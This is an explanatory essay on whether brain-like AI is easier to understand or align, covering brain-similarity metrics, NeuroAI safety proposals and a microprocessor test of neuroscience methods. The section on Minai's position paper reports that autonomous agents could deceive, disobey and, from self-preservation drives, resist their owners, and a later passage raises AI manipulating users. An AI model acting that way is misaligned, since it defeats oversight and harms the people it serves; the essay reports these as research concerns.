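# Why a brain-like AI system need not be understandable or aligned

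## The inference from brain-like to understandable to aligned

Brain-like artificial intelligence is AI that resembles a brain in its architecture, learning rule, internal activity or behaviour. Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience since the first artificial neural networks, mostly to build more capable machines. Some researchers now also expect a system that works more like a brain to be easier to understand. They expect a system that people understand, or one that thinks as people do, to be more likely to act on human values.

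That reasoning has two steps, and either could fail while the other holds. Whether each step holds depends largely on what "brain-like", "understandable" and "aligned" mean, and researchers use all three words in several senses.

### What it means for a network to resemble a brain

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight. A picture or a sentence enters the network as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights of the connections they came through, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that all its units take on for one input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to.

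A brain also responds to each sight or sound with a pattern of activity. Electrodes can record this pattern neuron by neuron in a small area. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain in less detail, by tracking blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The pattern that an input produces in a brain or a network is the system's representation of that input.

Brains and artificial networks do not have corresponding parts, so researchers compare their patterns of activity. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes an early comparison between monkey and human brains. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of common objects to macaque monkeys and to people, recording the monkeys' neurons with electrodes and scanning the people with fMRI. For each species, they measured how much the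 activity in a region that helps to recognise objects differed between every pair of pictures. Pictures that produced similar activity in the monkeys tended to produce similar activity in the people. Researchers can compare an artificial network with a brain in the same way. A brain score is a number that expresses how well a network's activity matches recorded brain activity.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares human brain activity with more than 600 language and vision models, the largest of which has 72 billion adjustable weights. During training, the models' match to brain activity improved before their performance did, which suggests that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to higher ability. The finding doesn't show whether anyone can understand these models or what goals they would pursue if they acted on their own.

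### Three properties that can come apart

Mechanistic legibility is the degree to which people can find out, in terms they can use, how a system computes what it does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example from a network that classifies images. Researchers found units that seemed to respond to curved lines, tested them with artificial curves of varying direction and bend, and then built a small circuit and set its weights by hand. This circuit reproduced the main findings from the trained one. Few explanations of large networks meet that standard. In language models, most individual units respond to a mixture of concepts, and estimates of the share that respond to only one range from 0 to 35 per cent.

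Representational alignment is how similarly a system and people internally organise the same things, for example which objects they treat as alike. A system can have more of it for animals than for tools.

A system is value-aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want or what is good for them. These can conflict, as when someone wants to smoke. Muttenthaler and colleagues call value alignment notoriously difficult to define and measure. Researchers usually judge it from behaviour, but good behaviour in a test does not show whether a model will behave well outside it.

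An explainable mechanism, concepts shared with people, and alignment can each occur without the other two. A technician can explain every spring and reel of an old mechanical slot machine, but the machine has no concepts and is designed to take the player's money. A telephone fraudster shares the victim's concepts closely, including what a worried grandparent will count as an emergency, but wants to steal the victim's savings, and nobody can trace how the fraudster's brain produces the next sentence. A good sniffer dog does what its handler wants, but it sorts luggage by smells the handler cannot detect, and no one knows in detail how its brain does so.

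So none of the three properties entails another in general. An advocate of brain-like AI can accept this, because the inference is only about brain-like AI systems that people are trying to make safe.

### The two steps as researchers state them

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, come close to stating the whole inference in one sentence. They want to add three components from their theory of the brain to language models: actions closely tied to the model's predictions, representations that combine parts at several levels, and a memory for particular episodes. They argue that these additions could lead to AI that is safe, interpretable, energy-efficient and human-like. The resemblance to the brain is architectural, and they claim only that it could help. In their design, the network that predicts what happens next is separate from the network that chooses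 actions. An engineer might well find such a system easier to inspect, but the benefit Rao and colleagues report for the separation is that the predictive network transfers to new tasks.

One way understanding is supposed to lead to value alignment is by letting people inspect what a model has learned. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that opacity hampers value alignment because people cannot tell which values a model has learned. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes interpretability, the study of what models do internally and why, as a possible way to detect bad values or goals before they cause harm. Someone still has to correct any fault they find. A more direct argument for alignment is that human values come with human-like minds, so copying the right parts of the mind would copy the values too.

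Mineault and colleagues argue mainly in this second, direct way. They say people cooperate and mostly refrain from harming each other partly because of the brain's architecture. If researchers learned which constraints the brain places on behaviour, and how, they might transfer them to AI and obtain "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". One co-author, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, illustrates why familiarity might matter with an image classifier that labels a cow as a camel because the cow is standing on sand, a mistake no person would make. He would consider a self-driving car that made such errors unacceptable even if its overall safety record beat that of human drivers. Zador would train AI through stages that follow the order of evolution, hoping that its remaining mistakes would be familiar to people.

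The roadmap is more cautious in its details than in its opening. Mineault and colleagues propose to copy selected properties of the human brain and leave out its known flaws. They have not yet seen a clear demonstration that further training on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to safety. They cite an attempt to train language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions, which gave null results, perhaps because there was too little data. They also call for stronger theory about when and why brain-inspired methods make a system safer.

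They expect particular brain-inspired features to make AI systems easier to understand. They describe the brain as a whole as a black box, much like an artificial network, and say that performance shaped both. Yet they recommend building neuroscience-inspired models that are transparent by design: models with separate modules, models whose units have positions in space, and sparse models, which have few connections or few active units. They also list better cognitive architectures among the methods that could help people verify that a system works as intended. These claims are narrower than the claim that a general resemblance to a brain makes a system understandable. They also summarise the programme of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wants to copy the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions. Byrnes considers the learned part of an adult brain too complex to understand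 directly, and would instead study its learning rule, its training data and the inborn circuits that steer it. So one can evidently have great hope for brain-like AI and still reject the inference from brain-like to understandable for the trained system.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, does assert the first step, from brain-like to understandable. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous agents that can cope with almost any situation in their environment. People can guess each other's motives because they share a biology, a kind of body and much experience. They can also do this to some extent with other species, since anyone who has run from danger can see why a bird flies off. AGI agents might have none of this in common with people. Minai would therefore make them more like living agents in their functional architecture, information processing, representations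 and drives. They would then be "intrinsically less alien", and people could analyse, understand and train them in more familiar ways, which would increase safety and trust.

Minai hopes only for "bounded alignment", a limited value alignment in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and would ask no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. The autonomy, creativity and self-motivation that make an agent useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. A brain-like design is not enough to align it. The agent also needs ethical teaching at every stage of its development, and even values learned this deeply may fail under stress or bad influence. Minai thinks that analysing an agent's mechanism gives incomplete evidence about its value alignment, and will probably become infeasible in very large systems that keep learning by themselves.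 The paper also treats self-preservation as fundamental to general intelligence and derives dominance-seeking from it, so an agent with these drives could resist its owners for the same reasons a human or animal might.

Zador and Minai both rely on a kind of understanding that differs from mechanistic legibility: the familiarity that lets a dog owner predict the dog without knowing any neuroscience. Resemblance in behaviour may well provide this useful familiarity, but it works only as long as whatever produces the behaviour is familiar too. If an agent behaved like a human but had quite different goals, people's usual ways of reading one another would mislead them, and they would need legibility to discover the difference.

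Even the claim that familiarity helps understanding lacks a direct test. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue for AI that reasons as its users do and reports that reasoning faithfully. They asked 150 people in the United States to imagine three equally accurate systems: one that could not explain its decisions, one that explained them accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one that explained them accurately and reasoned like a thoughtful person. Of the respondents, 86.6 per cent could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like reasoner, and a statistically significant majority chose it in 5 of 16 domains, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. The survey measured preferences, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis that people would also understand such a system better "has not been tested directly".

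Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, leaves legibility aside and goes from brain data straight to values. Developers often shape a chatbot's behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate its outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours outputs with a high predicted rating. Ratings capture only part of how people value things, and Donoso suspects that this partly explains why value alignment remains imperfect. The proposed remedy, "reinforcement learning from human brain", is to record the raters' brains as well, in regions that respond to reward and value. For an input x and an output y, training would then maximise the average of

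r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

r is the reward that the second model learned from ratings, and B is a single number from the measured or predicted brain signal. The last term keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In that term, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and earlier versions assign to the output. α sets the weight of the brain signal, and β sets the weight of the last term. When α is zero, the formula is the same as in the ordinary method.

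Donoso offers this as theory, and as a complement to ratings. He concedes that brain recordings are noisy, that a model might fit the quirks of a few people's brains, and that there is "no guarantee" that neural signals can overcome all the limits that separate current models from human-level intelligence. He cites one early success, in which electrical recordings from the scalp helped fit an image-generation model's outputs to human preferences.

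A harder problem is that B would measure signals of reward and value, which bear on what a person wants at that moment, and people respond to flattery. Donoso suggests also monitoring signs of self-control, which might help separate impulse from considered judgment. But a model that predicts human reactions more accurately can still be used for purposes other than the user's. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) raises the possibility that systems that model emotion or social cognition could manipulate their users.

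### How strong a claim?

"Brain-like, so understandable, so aligned" could mean that being brain-like guarantees that a system is understandable and aligned, that it makes these properties more likely, or that it makes them easier to achieve. None of these proposals claims a guarantee, though readers can easily think they do.

The claim that brain-like systems are guaranteed to be understandable and aligned fails if even one system is brain-like in the stated respect but is not understandable or pursues the wrong goals. That respect has to be specified beforehand, because otherwise a defender of the claim can always reply that the system was not brain-like enough.

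The same counterexample does not refute the claim about probability, just as one sober driver's crash does not refute the claim that driving sober is safer. Testing the claim requires comparing many systems that differ in brain-likeness and in little else, which is hard to arrange. If brain-likeness rises with ability, as *Alignment between Brains and AI* suggests, and developers also give their most capable models the most safety training, then brain-like models will look better behaved even if the resemblance does nothing to improve their behavior.

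Probable steps also do not guarantee a probable conclusion. Suppose a collection holds 100 systems, all legible, of which 90 are simple tools that do what their owners want and 10 are brain-like agents that do not. Every brain-like system in the collection is legible, and 90 per cent of the legible systems are value-aligned, but none of the brain-like systems is. Someone with good evidence for each step therefore still has to check whether the brain-like systems themselves are value-aligned.

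Most of these authors need the claim that brain-likeness makes a system easier to understand or align. Muttenthaler and colleagues make a version of this claim about representations. They write that matching human representations is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching human outputs, but that it might prepare a model for more targeted work on its values. Such a claim can be true even if most brain-like systems turn out badly because nobody does the work. To test it, researchers would hold the effort constant. They could give one team the same tools and the same amount of time with a brain-like network and an ordinary one of equal ability, and compare how much of each mechanism the team recovers. Or they could count how many human ratings each network needs before its behaviour reaches a set standard.

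Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings are worth collecting for training only where they provide information that behaviour cannot reveal, or more information for the same money. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the best fMRI result in their survey is just under 7. By that measure, it is still hard to learn more about people's values by recording their brains than by asking them.

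## What a brain-similarity score measures and what it leaves open

*Alignment between Brains and AI* concludes that training for performance drives AI systems towards "brain-like computational strategies". Its evidence is a set of brain scores, which compare only patterns of activity. Two systems can match a brain's patterns equally well while using different strategies, and people may be able to understand only one of them. How much researchers can infer from a high score about a system's strategy, or about whether people can understand it, depends on how they calculate the score.

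### Predicting a brain response from a model

Linear predictivity expresses how well a weighted sum of a model's units predicts a brain response. Suppose an experimenter shows someone n pictures and records the response of one voxel, a small cube of brain tissue in an fMRI scan. The responses form a list, y. The experimenter then runs the same pictures through the model and writes the activity of one layer into a table, X, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Ridge regression finds the weights w, one per unit, that minimise

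‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖y − Xw‖² is the sum of squared prediction errors, and λ‖w‖² penalizes large weights. The penalty is needed because a layer often has more units than the experiment has pictures. Without it, many sets of weights would fit the recorded responses perfectly, including the noise, and then predict new responses badly. The experimenter chooses λ by testing several values on parts of the data left out of the fit.

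The score itself comes from pictures that played no part in the fitting:

score = corr(y_test, X_test w)

The experimenter repeats this for every voxel or neuron, takes the mean or median, and usually reports the score for the model's best layer. Instead of the correlation, some researchers report R², the share of the variance in the responses that the predictions explain.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a brain does not respond identically to the same picture twice and the scanner adds noise. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score the data allow, called the noise ceiling, and divide the raw score by it. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) calculate the ceiling as the square root of the product of two consistencies. The first is how well the responses in one half of the repetitions agree with those in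 the other half, and the second is how well the predictions agree when the weights are fitted to each half separately. If these are 0.4 and 0.9, the ceiling is √0.36 = 0.6, and a raw correlation of 0.45 becomes a corrected score of 0.75. A reader who sees only the corrected score cannot tell that the raw correlation explains only about a fifth of the variance in the recorded responses.

### Comparing which inputs count as alike

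Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method behind Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of monkeys and people, needs no fitted weights. Researchers commonly measure the difference between the patterns for two pictures i and j by correlation distance:

D_ij = 1 − corr(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is the pattern that picture i produces across all units. The distance is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together across the units and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The distances for all pairs form a dissimilarity matrix. The experimenter builds one matrix for the model and one for the brain, and the score is the correlation between their entries, counting each pair once:

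RSA = corr(D_model, D_brain)

With 102 pictures there are 5,151 pairs. Some researchers use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns, instead of correlation distance. *Alignment between Brains and AI* measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to RSA.

### The same score with unreadable units

A layer might have two units, one that responds to faces and one that responds to outdoor scenes. Each has the value 1 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so anyone could label the units after seeing their values for a few pictures. Each picture can be plotted as a point, with the face unit's value f on one axis and the outdoor unit's value o on the other. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees around the origin gives two new units with the values u = (f − o)/√2 and v = (f + o)/√2.

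| Picture | Face unit f | Outdoor unit o | New unit u | New unit v | Predicted voxel response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portrait in a room | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Face on a beach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3 |

The new units are mixtures. Unit u has the same value for an empty room as for a face on a beach, and unit v has the same value for a portrait as for an empty beach. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would struggle to label either.

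The two layers get nearly the same score. Suppose a voxel's response is 2 for a face plus 1 for an outdoor scene. In the original layer, the weights 2 and 1 predict it perfectly. In the rotated layer, the weights 0.71 and 2.12 produce the same four predictions. The squared weights add up to 5 in both cases, so the ridge penalty is the same. This holds for any layer activations X, rotation Q and weights w, because (XQ)(Qᵀw) = Xw and Qᵀw is as long as w. Ridge regression therefore makes identical predictions from both layers, both for new pictures and for the ones used to fit it.

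The rotation also leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The portrait and the empty beach are 1.41 apart before and after it, so RSA with Euclidean distance gives both layers the same score.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lists RSA among the measures that rotation leaves unchanged, but this isn't strictly true of RSA with correlation distance. Correlation subtracts each pattern's average across units, and rotation can change that average. With a third unit that is always silent, the correlation distance between the portrait (1, 0, 0) and the empty beach (0, 1, 0) is 1.5 before the rotation and 1 after it. For a typical rotation of a large layer, the change is small if the units' average activity is near zero, but can be larger if most units are active at once. This version of RSA is therefore somewhat sensitive to rotation, but it doesn't measure whether the units are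 readable.

The rotation destroys no information. Adding u and v and dividing by √2 gives back f, so the face concept is still present as a direction in the layer's activity, and an investigator who knows the direction can read it. Finding the direction is harder than in the original layer, because it could be any direction in the plane rather than one of two candidates, and a real layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two.

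Khosla and Williams rotated the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in this way. Many of its 64 filters detect edges at particular angles. After a random rotation, hardly any recognisable edge detectors remained, yet the two versions are equivalent under CKA and two other common measures. Researchers commonly go further than rotation. To save computing time, *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) both replace a layer's units with several thousand random weighted sums of those units before fitting anything. This works because the mixing reduces accuracy only slightly.

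### Why trained networks might share units anyway

One could reply that nobody trains rotated networks, so the practical question is whether networks that match a brain's activity also tend to match it unit by unit.

Khosla and Williams have some evidence that units are not arbitrary. They devised a score that pairs individual units across two networks, then gradually rotated one network. The score fell as the rotation increased, including for networks with different random starting weights, architectures or training images. Their explanation is that a network applies its nonlinear step to each unit separately. A common version of this step, called ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so it matters which quantities have their own units.

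In the four-picture example, ReLU leaves the face and outdoor units unchanged because they are never negative. In the rotated layer, it changes u for the empty beach from −0.71 to 0. Now u is positive only for the portrait, so it signals "a face and not outdoors". No weighted sum of f and o can reproduce that signal, so the two layers no longer match perfectly, as they did before ReLU.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this observation into theorems. They consider two networks that match up to a linear map, meaning that weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's. If the networks match in this way at two adjacent layers, and the task really uses the nonlinear step of every unit in the earlier layer, then the individual units of that layer must match too, apart from their order and scale. When the task uses only some of the units, the guaranteed share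 of matching units is at least

m / d

where m is the smallest number of units with which the layer could do its part of the task, and d is the number it has. If a task needs 300 units and the layer has 1,000, the guarantee covers 30 per cent of them. For networks without redundant units, Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a match at the final layer generally spreads back through the earlier ones. They conclude that hard tasks leave few minimal solutions, so that the choice of score matters less than critics think.

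This is a serious answer to the rotation argument, but it applies only under strict conditions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained models are minimal in their sense. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the guarantee covers units inside each block but not the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The theorems also assume a perfect or nearly perfect linear match, and real models are far from matching brains that closely.

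If the conditions did hold, each unit of the model would correspond to a neuron and be as easy to interpret as that neuron. Khosla and Williams point out that neurons in regions for navigation, decision-making and complex perception often respond to mixtures of features. A model that perfectly matched such a region would reproduce these mixed responses.

### What else the model may contain

The experimenter could add a third unit to the readable layer that responds with 10 when a picture has a gold frame. Only the portrait and the empty beach have one. The voxel does not respond to frames, so ridge regression can give the new unit a weight of 0, keep the weights of 2 and 1 for the others, and make the same predictions as before. If the experimenter added a thousand such units, some would correlate with the voxel by chance in a small data set, get small weights, and make predictions for new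 pictures slightly worse, but this effect fades with enough data.

A linear predictivity score measures whether a model contains the information that drives the recorded brain responses. It reveals little about what else the model contains, because adding content unrelated to the brain data need not lower the score. A model that predicts visual cortex perfectly might also contain everything it needs to plan a fraud and score no lower. This matters for value alignment because most brain recordings in this field come from people looking at pictures or listening to stories, which need not engage whatever produces a system's goals.

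RSA behaves differently because its distances count every unit. In the example, the gold-frame unit raises the distance between the empty room and the portrait from 1 to about 10, while the portrait and the empty beach stay 1.41 apart. Yamins and Nayebi show that even duplicating some of a network's units can greatly change its RSA score without affecting a linear fit. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two systems compute differently.

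*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment that trained networks to solve a task while penalising their similarity to a reference network. A network could keep a full copy of the reference solution and still push RSA and CKA towards zero by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity. This padding would also push linear predictivity from the reference to the new network towards zero, because the reference cannot predict it. The experiment therefore used predictivity from the new network to the reference, which stays high when a copy is present. A standard brain score also runs in this direction, from model to brain, so it is good at detecting a copy but poor at detecting padding.

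Researchers could also run the regression from brain to model, to see how much of the model the brain data account for. At present, a poor result would be hard to interpret. Han and colleagues cite an estimate of 35 million neurons in the primary visual cortex of primates, but experiments usually record from a few hundred sites across several areas. A model unit that the recordings fail to predict might closely match a neuron that nobody recorded.

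Even the part of a model that does predict the brain may do so by accident. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva describes how language models trained only on text predict activity in regions of auditory cortex that process speech sounds. The models represent the number of letters in a word, and longer written words tend to have more of the sounds that the auditory cortex tracks. When Toneva's group disrupted the information about word length inside a model, the model could no longer predict activity there. They noticed the problem only because researchers already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar region, the same score might have been mistaken for evidence that the model and the brain share a mechanism.

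### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows the brain's full design, so comparing models with a brain cannot show whether the best-scoring model is the right one. Han and colleagues therefore used artificial networks in place of the brain, much as an earlier study had tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network, without measurement noise, and scored six candidate architectures against them. The correct architecture was always among the candidates, in most cases as a separately trained copy with different starting weights. If the scores could not identify the right architecture under these conditions, they would be very unlikely to identify the brain's.

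With linear predictivity, the correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong candidate scored highest for several layers of three of the networks. For some layers of ResNet18, a purely feedforward network, the best score belonged to CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. Someone who trusted that ranking would have wrongly inferred that ResNet18 has feedback connections too, and neuroscientists have used similar rankings to argue that the visual system has them. With CKA, the correct architecture always ranked first, though sometimes by a small margin.

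No candidate model will be an exact copy of a brain, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores reveal a general design principle. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, with 14 vision transformers, which combine information from distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention. None of the 26 was identical to the target. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily in almost all layers. When the target was ResNet34, a convolutional network, the groups did not differ significantly on CKA for seven of its layers, or on linear predictivity for six.

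That weakens the inference from CKA to "brain-like computational strategies", because convolution and attention are different strategies by any ordinary standard. *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports a correlation of 0.89 between language models' scores on a set of ability tests and how closely their activity matches the brain's. If the correlation is real, it shows that more capable models have activity more like the brain's, but not whether they compute it in a similar way.

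Han and colleagues also offer an optimistic reading of their results. The scores identified architectures reasonably often, and they did better in deeper layers, with natural images rather than textures and noise, and with more recorded units. When the researchers compared models with real recordings from monkeys, very different designs scored almost the same in three visual areas, but in primary visual cortex, networks with that area's known properties built in scored clearly higher. So a higher score can sometimes reflect the right mechanism. But there may not be much room for improvement, because AlexNet predicted the monkeys' brain activity about as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

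### Is the model as close to a brain as another brain is?

A score of 0.4 means little without something to compare it with. Feather and colleagues propose a standard called the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine's conversation can be told apart from a person's. A researcher chooses a similarity score and calculates it for every pair of brains in the data, then for the model paired with each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of scores and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from one another. A model of a whole organism would also have to behave indistinguishably from it.

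The proposal improves on a bare ranking, because a ranking always has a winner, even if every model is bad. It also shows where models match the brain poorly. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals on common data sets for monkey object recognition, but fall far short of it in a frontal region tested while monkeys predicted the movement of objects.

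Critics might say that the test is too easy to pass, because a statistical test will often miss a real difference when the data come from few animals or noisy recordings. Feather and colleagues accept that many models can pass when the data are poor, and reply that a pass then shows the need for better data. They also respond to the worry that researchers will tune models to one score, saying that the test works with any score and that researchers should use several. But the test has the same limits as whichever score it uses. For example, if a model passes with linear predictivity, every rotated version of that model passes too.

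Feather and colleagues also argue that predictive models help people understand the brain, because an experimenter can inspect every computation in an artificial network but very few in a living brain. This advantage comes from the network being artificial, so a network unlike the brain offers it too.

### Forty-seven vision models and ten brains

Höfling and colleagues applied this standard to 47 vision models, using fMRI data from 10 people who watched three-second video clips. They used 1,000 clips for fitting and selection and another 102 for testing. Every participant saw each test clip ten times. They scored 19 visual regions separately.

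Models that differ in architecture, training data and training goal scored about equally well. The best overall were members of the V-JEPA 2 family, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos. Versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and VGGT, which learns to recover three-dimensional structure from views of a scene, were close behind. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as equivalent to the best model if its average score fell within that model's 95 per cent confidence interval, and most brain regions had several equivalent models. The score therefore gives a neuroscientist little reason to prefer one account of visual cortex to another.

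On linear predictivity, the best model matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in 13 of the 19 regions, and reached 79 to 97 per cent of that agreement in the other six. On RSA, no model exceeded 86 per cent in any region. Whether today's models are as brain-like as another person's brain therefore depends on the score used.

The human reference for linear predictivity was also low. In primary visual cortex, one of the V-JEPA 2 models explained 17 per cent of the variance in the test responses, more than one person's recordings explained of another's. This comparison unfairly favours the model, because its activity contains no scanner noise, unlike a person's recordings. Höfling and colleagues therefore calculated a second reference by averaging nine people's activity and using the average to predict the tenth person's. This reference was substantially higher, and they suggest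 it may be a more meaningful target.

### A stricter test across regions

To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues looked at relations between regions. They scored one person's activity in a single region, such as primary visual cortex, against all 19 regions of another person. These 19 scores are the region's alignment pattern. They are typically high for the same region and closely related ones, and lower for others. A model layer also has a pattern, made up of its scores against the same 19 regions. If the layer resembles primary visual cortex, the two patterns should rise and fall together, and their correlation measures how closely they do.

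The patterns were stable from person to person, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.91 on RSA, depending on the region. For six regions, the patterns also resembled the anatomical connections found in scans of 1,065 other people more than chance would predict, which suggests that they reflect something about how the brain is organised, at least in those regions.

No model matched the brain's patterns as well as another brain did. The models with the best ordinary scores often did not match the patterns best, and the high-scoring V-JEPA 2 models matched them poorly in most regions. For most regions, Höfling and colleagues found few models that were among the best on both measures.

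They explain the failure using the visual system, where features become more complex from primary visual cortex to higher regions. A good model of primary visual cortex should therefore predict the higher regions less well. A layer rich enough to predict all of them is a useful tool for tasks such as forecasting how neurons will respond to a new image, but it is a poor model of the computation in any one region. Höfling and colleagues think that ordinary scores may be enough to identify a good predictive tool, but that claims about a shared computation need stronger evidence, including experiments that intervene on the system.

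Their stricter test makes it harder for a model to score well just by containing many features. It does not solve the rotation problem, because an alignment pattern is a list of ordinary scores, and rotating a layer changes none of the 19 scores when they are computed with linear predictivity. A model could therefore pass even if nobody can label its units. Researchers who want to know whether people can read a model's units have to measure that separately, for instance by having people rate the units.

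## Neuroscience methods tested on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used a computer chip in place of a brain to test neuroscientists' methods for working out mechanisms, much as Han and colleagues later used artificial networks to test similarity scores. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip, could record every signal in it, and could interfere with any part. If the methods fail even under these conditions, complete access to a brain-like AI system may not make it understandable either.

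Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* uses a chip because neuroscientists face a circular problem. They need the right data to tell whether a method of analysis is useful, but they need a working method to tell whether data are useful. A chip's design is known, so they can check the method's answer against it.

### A broken radio and an unfamiliar computer

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio, knowing only that it is a box that plays music. They sort its hundred or so components by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time from working radios. One biologist finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long, extendable metal object. This object is named the Most Important Component. A student then shows that some radios work without it but need a graphite object, the Really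 Important Component. Later, somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. The first object is an antenna, and the second is presumably an antenna for another waveband. The biologists' findings are correct, but they don't explain how a radio turns radio waves into music.

Lazebnik concedes that such findings sometimes allow a repair, for example when one component has visibly burnt out. They are much less useful when several adjustable components are out of tune, because the fault doesn't show in the components' appearance or connections. Engineers could fix the radio because they share a precise, quantitative language for circuits and can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. Lazebnik answers the objection that living cells are too complex for this approach by arguing that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better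 on a complex one.

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a group of neuroscientists studying a desktop computer. One puts an EEG cap, which normally records electrical activity from the scalp, on the motherboard. Others build a heat camera and find that opening a file involves a "network" of processor, memory, disk controller and disk. After comparing 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they can diagnose the fault from the pattern of heat. Another pushes an electrode into the processor's arithmetic circuits, finds a spot that is active for certain numbers, and calls it a number representation area. The last collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

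In Brown's story, researchers can diagnose a broken computer without knowing how a working one calculates. Brown uses the story to argue that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms to test its findings against, not that the brain is a computer. Because the story is fiction, Brown could make the scientists fail, but Jonas and Kording ran neuroscience analyses on a real microprocessor design.

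### What engineers know about the chip

The MOS 6502 is a simple processor from 1975 that powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors connect. The list of these connections, called a netlist, is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, a complete map of the connections in a nervous system.

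The netlist made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal. The games ran without a player because the simulation was too slow and did not include the joystick hardware.

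Engineers understand this chip at several levels. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one of them controls whether current flows between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, whose output is 0 or 1 depending on its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of them is. Together, these two gates can add the lowest digits of two binary numbers:

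| First digit | Second digit | Sum digit (XOR) | Carry (AND) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each higher digit needs a few more gates, because its adder must also add the carry from the digit before. A row of eight adders can add two bytes, which are binary numbers of eight digits. The adders belong to the arithmetic logic unit. Other modules include the registers, which store a byte each, and the instruction decoder. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and the decoder turns it into signals that switch other modules on or off. The arithmetic logic unit might then add the contents of two registers and store the result. The chip then reads the next instruction in the long list that makes up a game.

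Jonas and Kording would be satisfied with an account that divides the chip into modules, explains what each module does with its inputs, and shows how smaller parts produce that result. Such an account mostly ignores individual transistors. Many electrical engineering students can give one, so the standard isn't unreasonably high.

### Maps, recordings and statistics

Jonas and Kording began with the netlist. They used an algorithm they had designed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their pattern of connections. One type contained transistors that hold information from one clock tick to the next, and two others mostly contained inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global wiring. They did not explain how the chip carries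 out an instruction. Still, nobody could have simulated the chip without the netlist.

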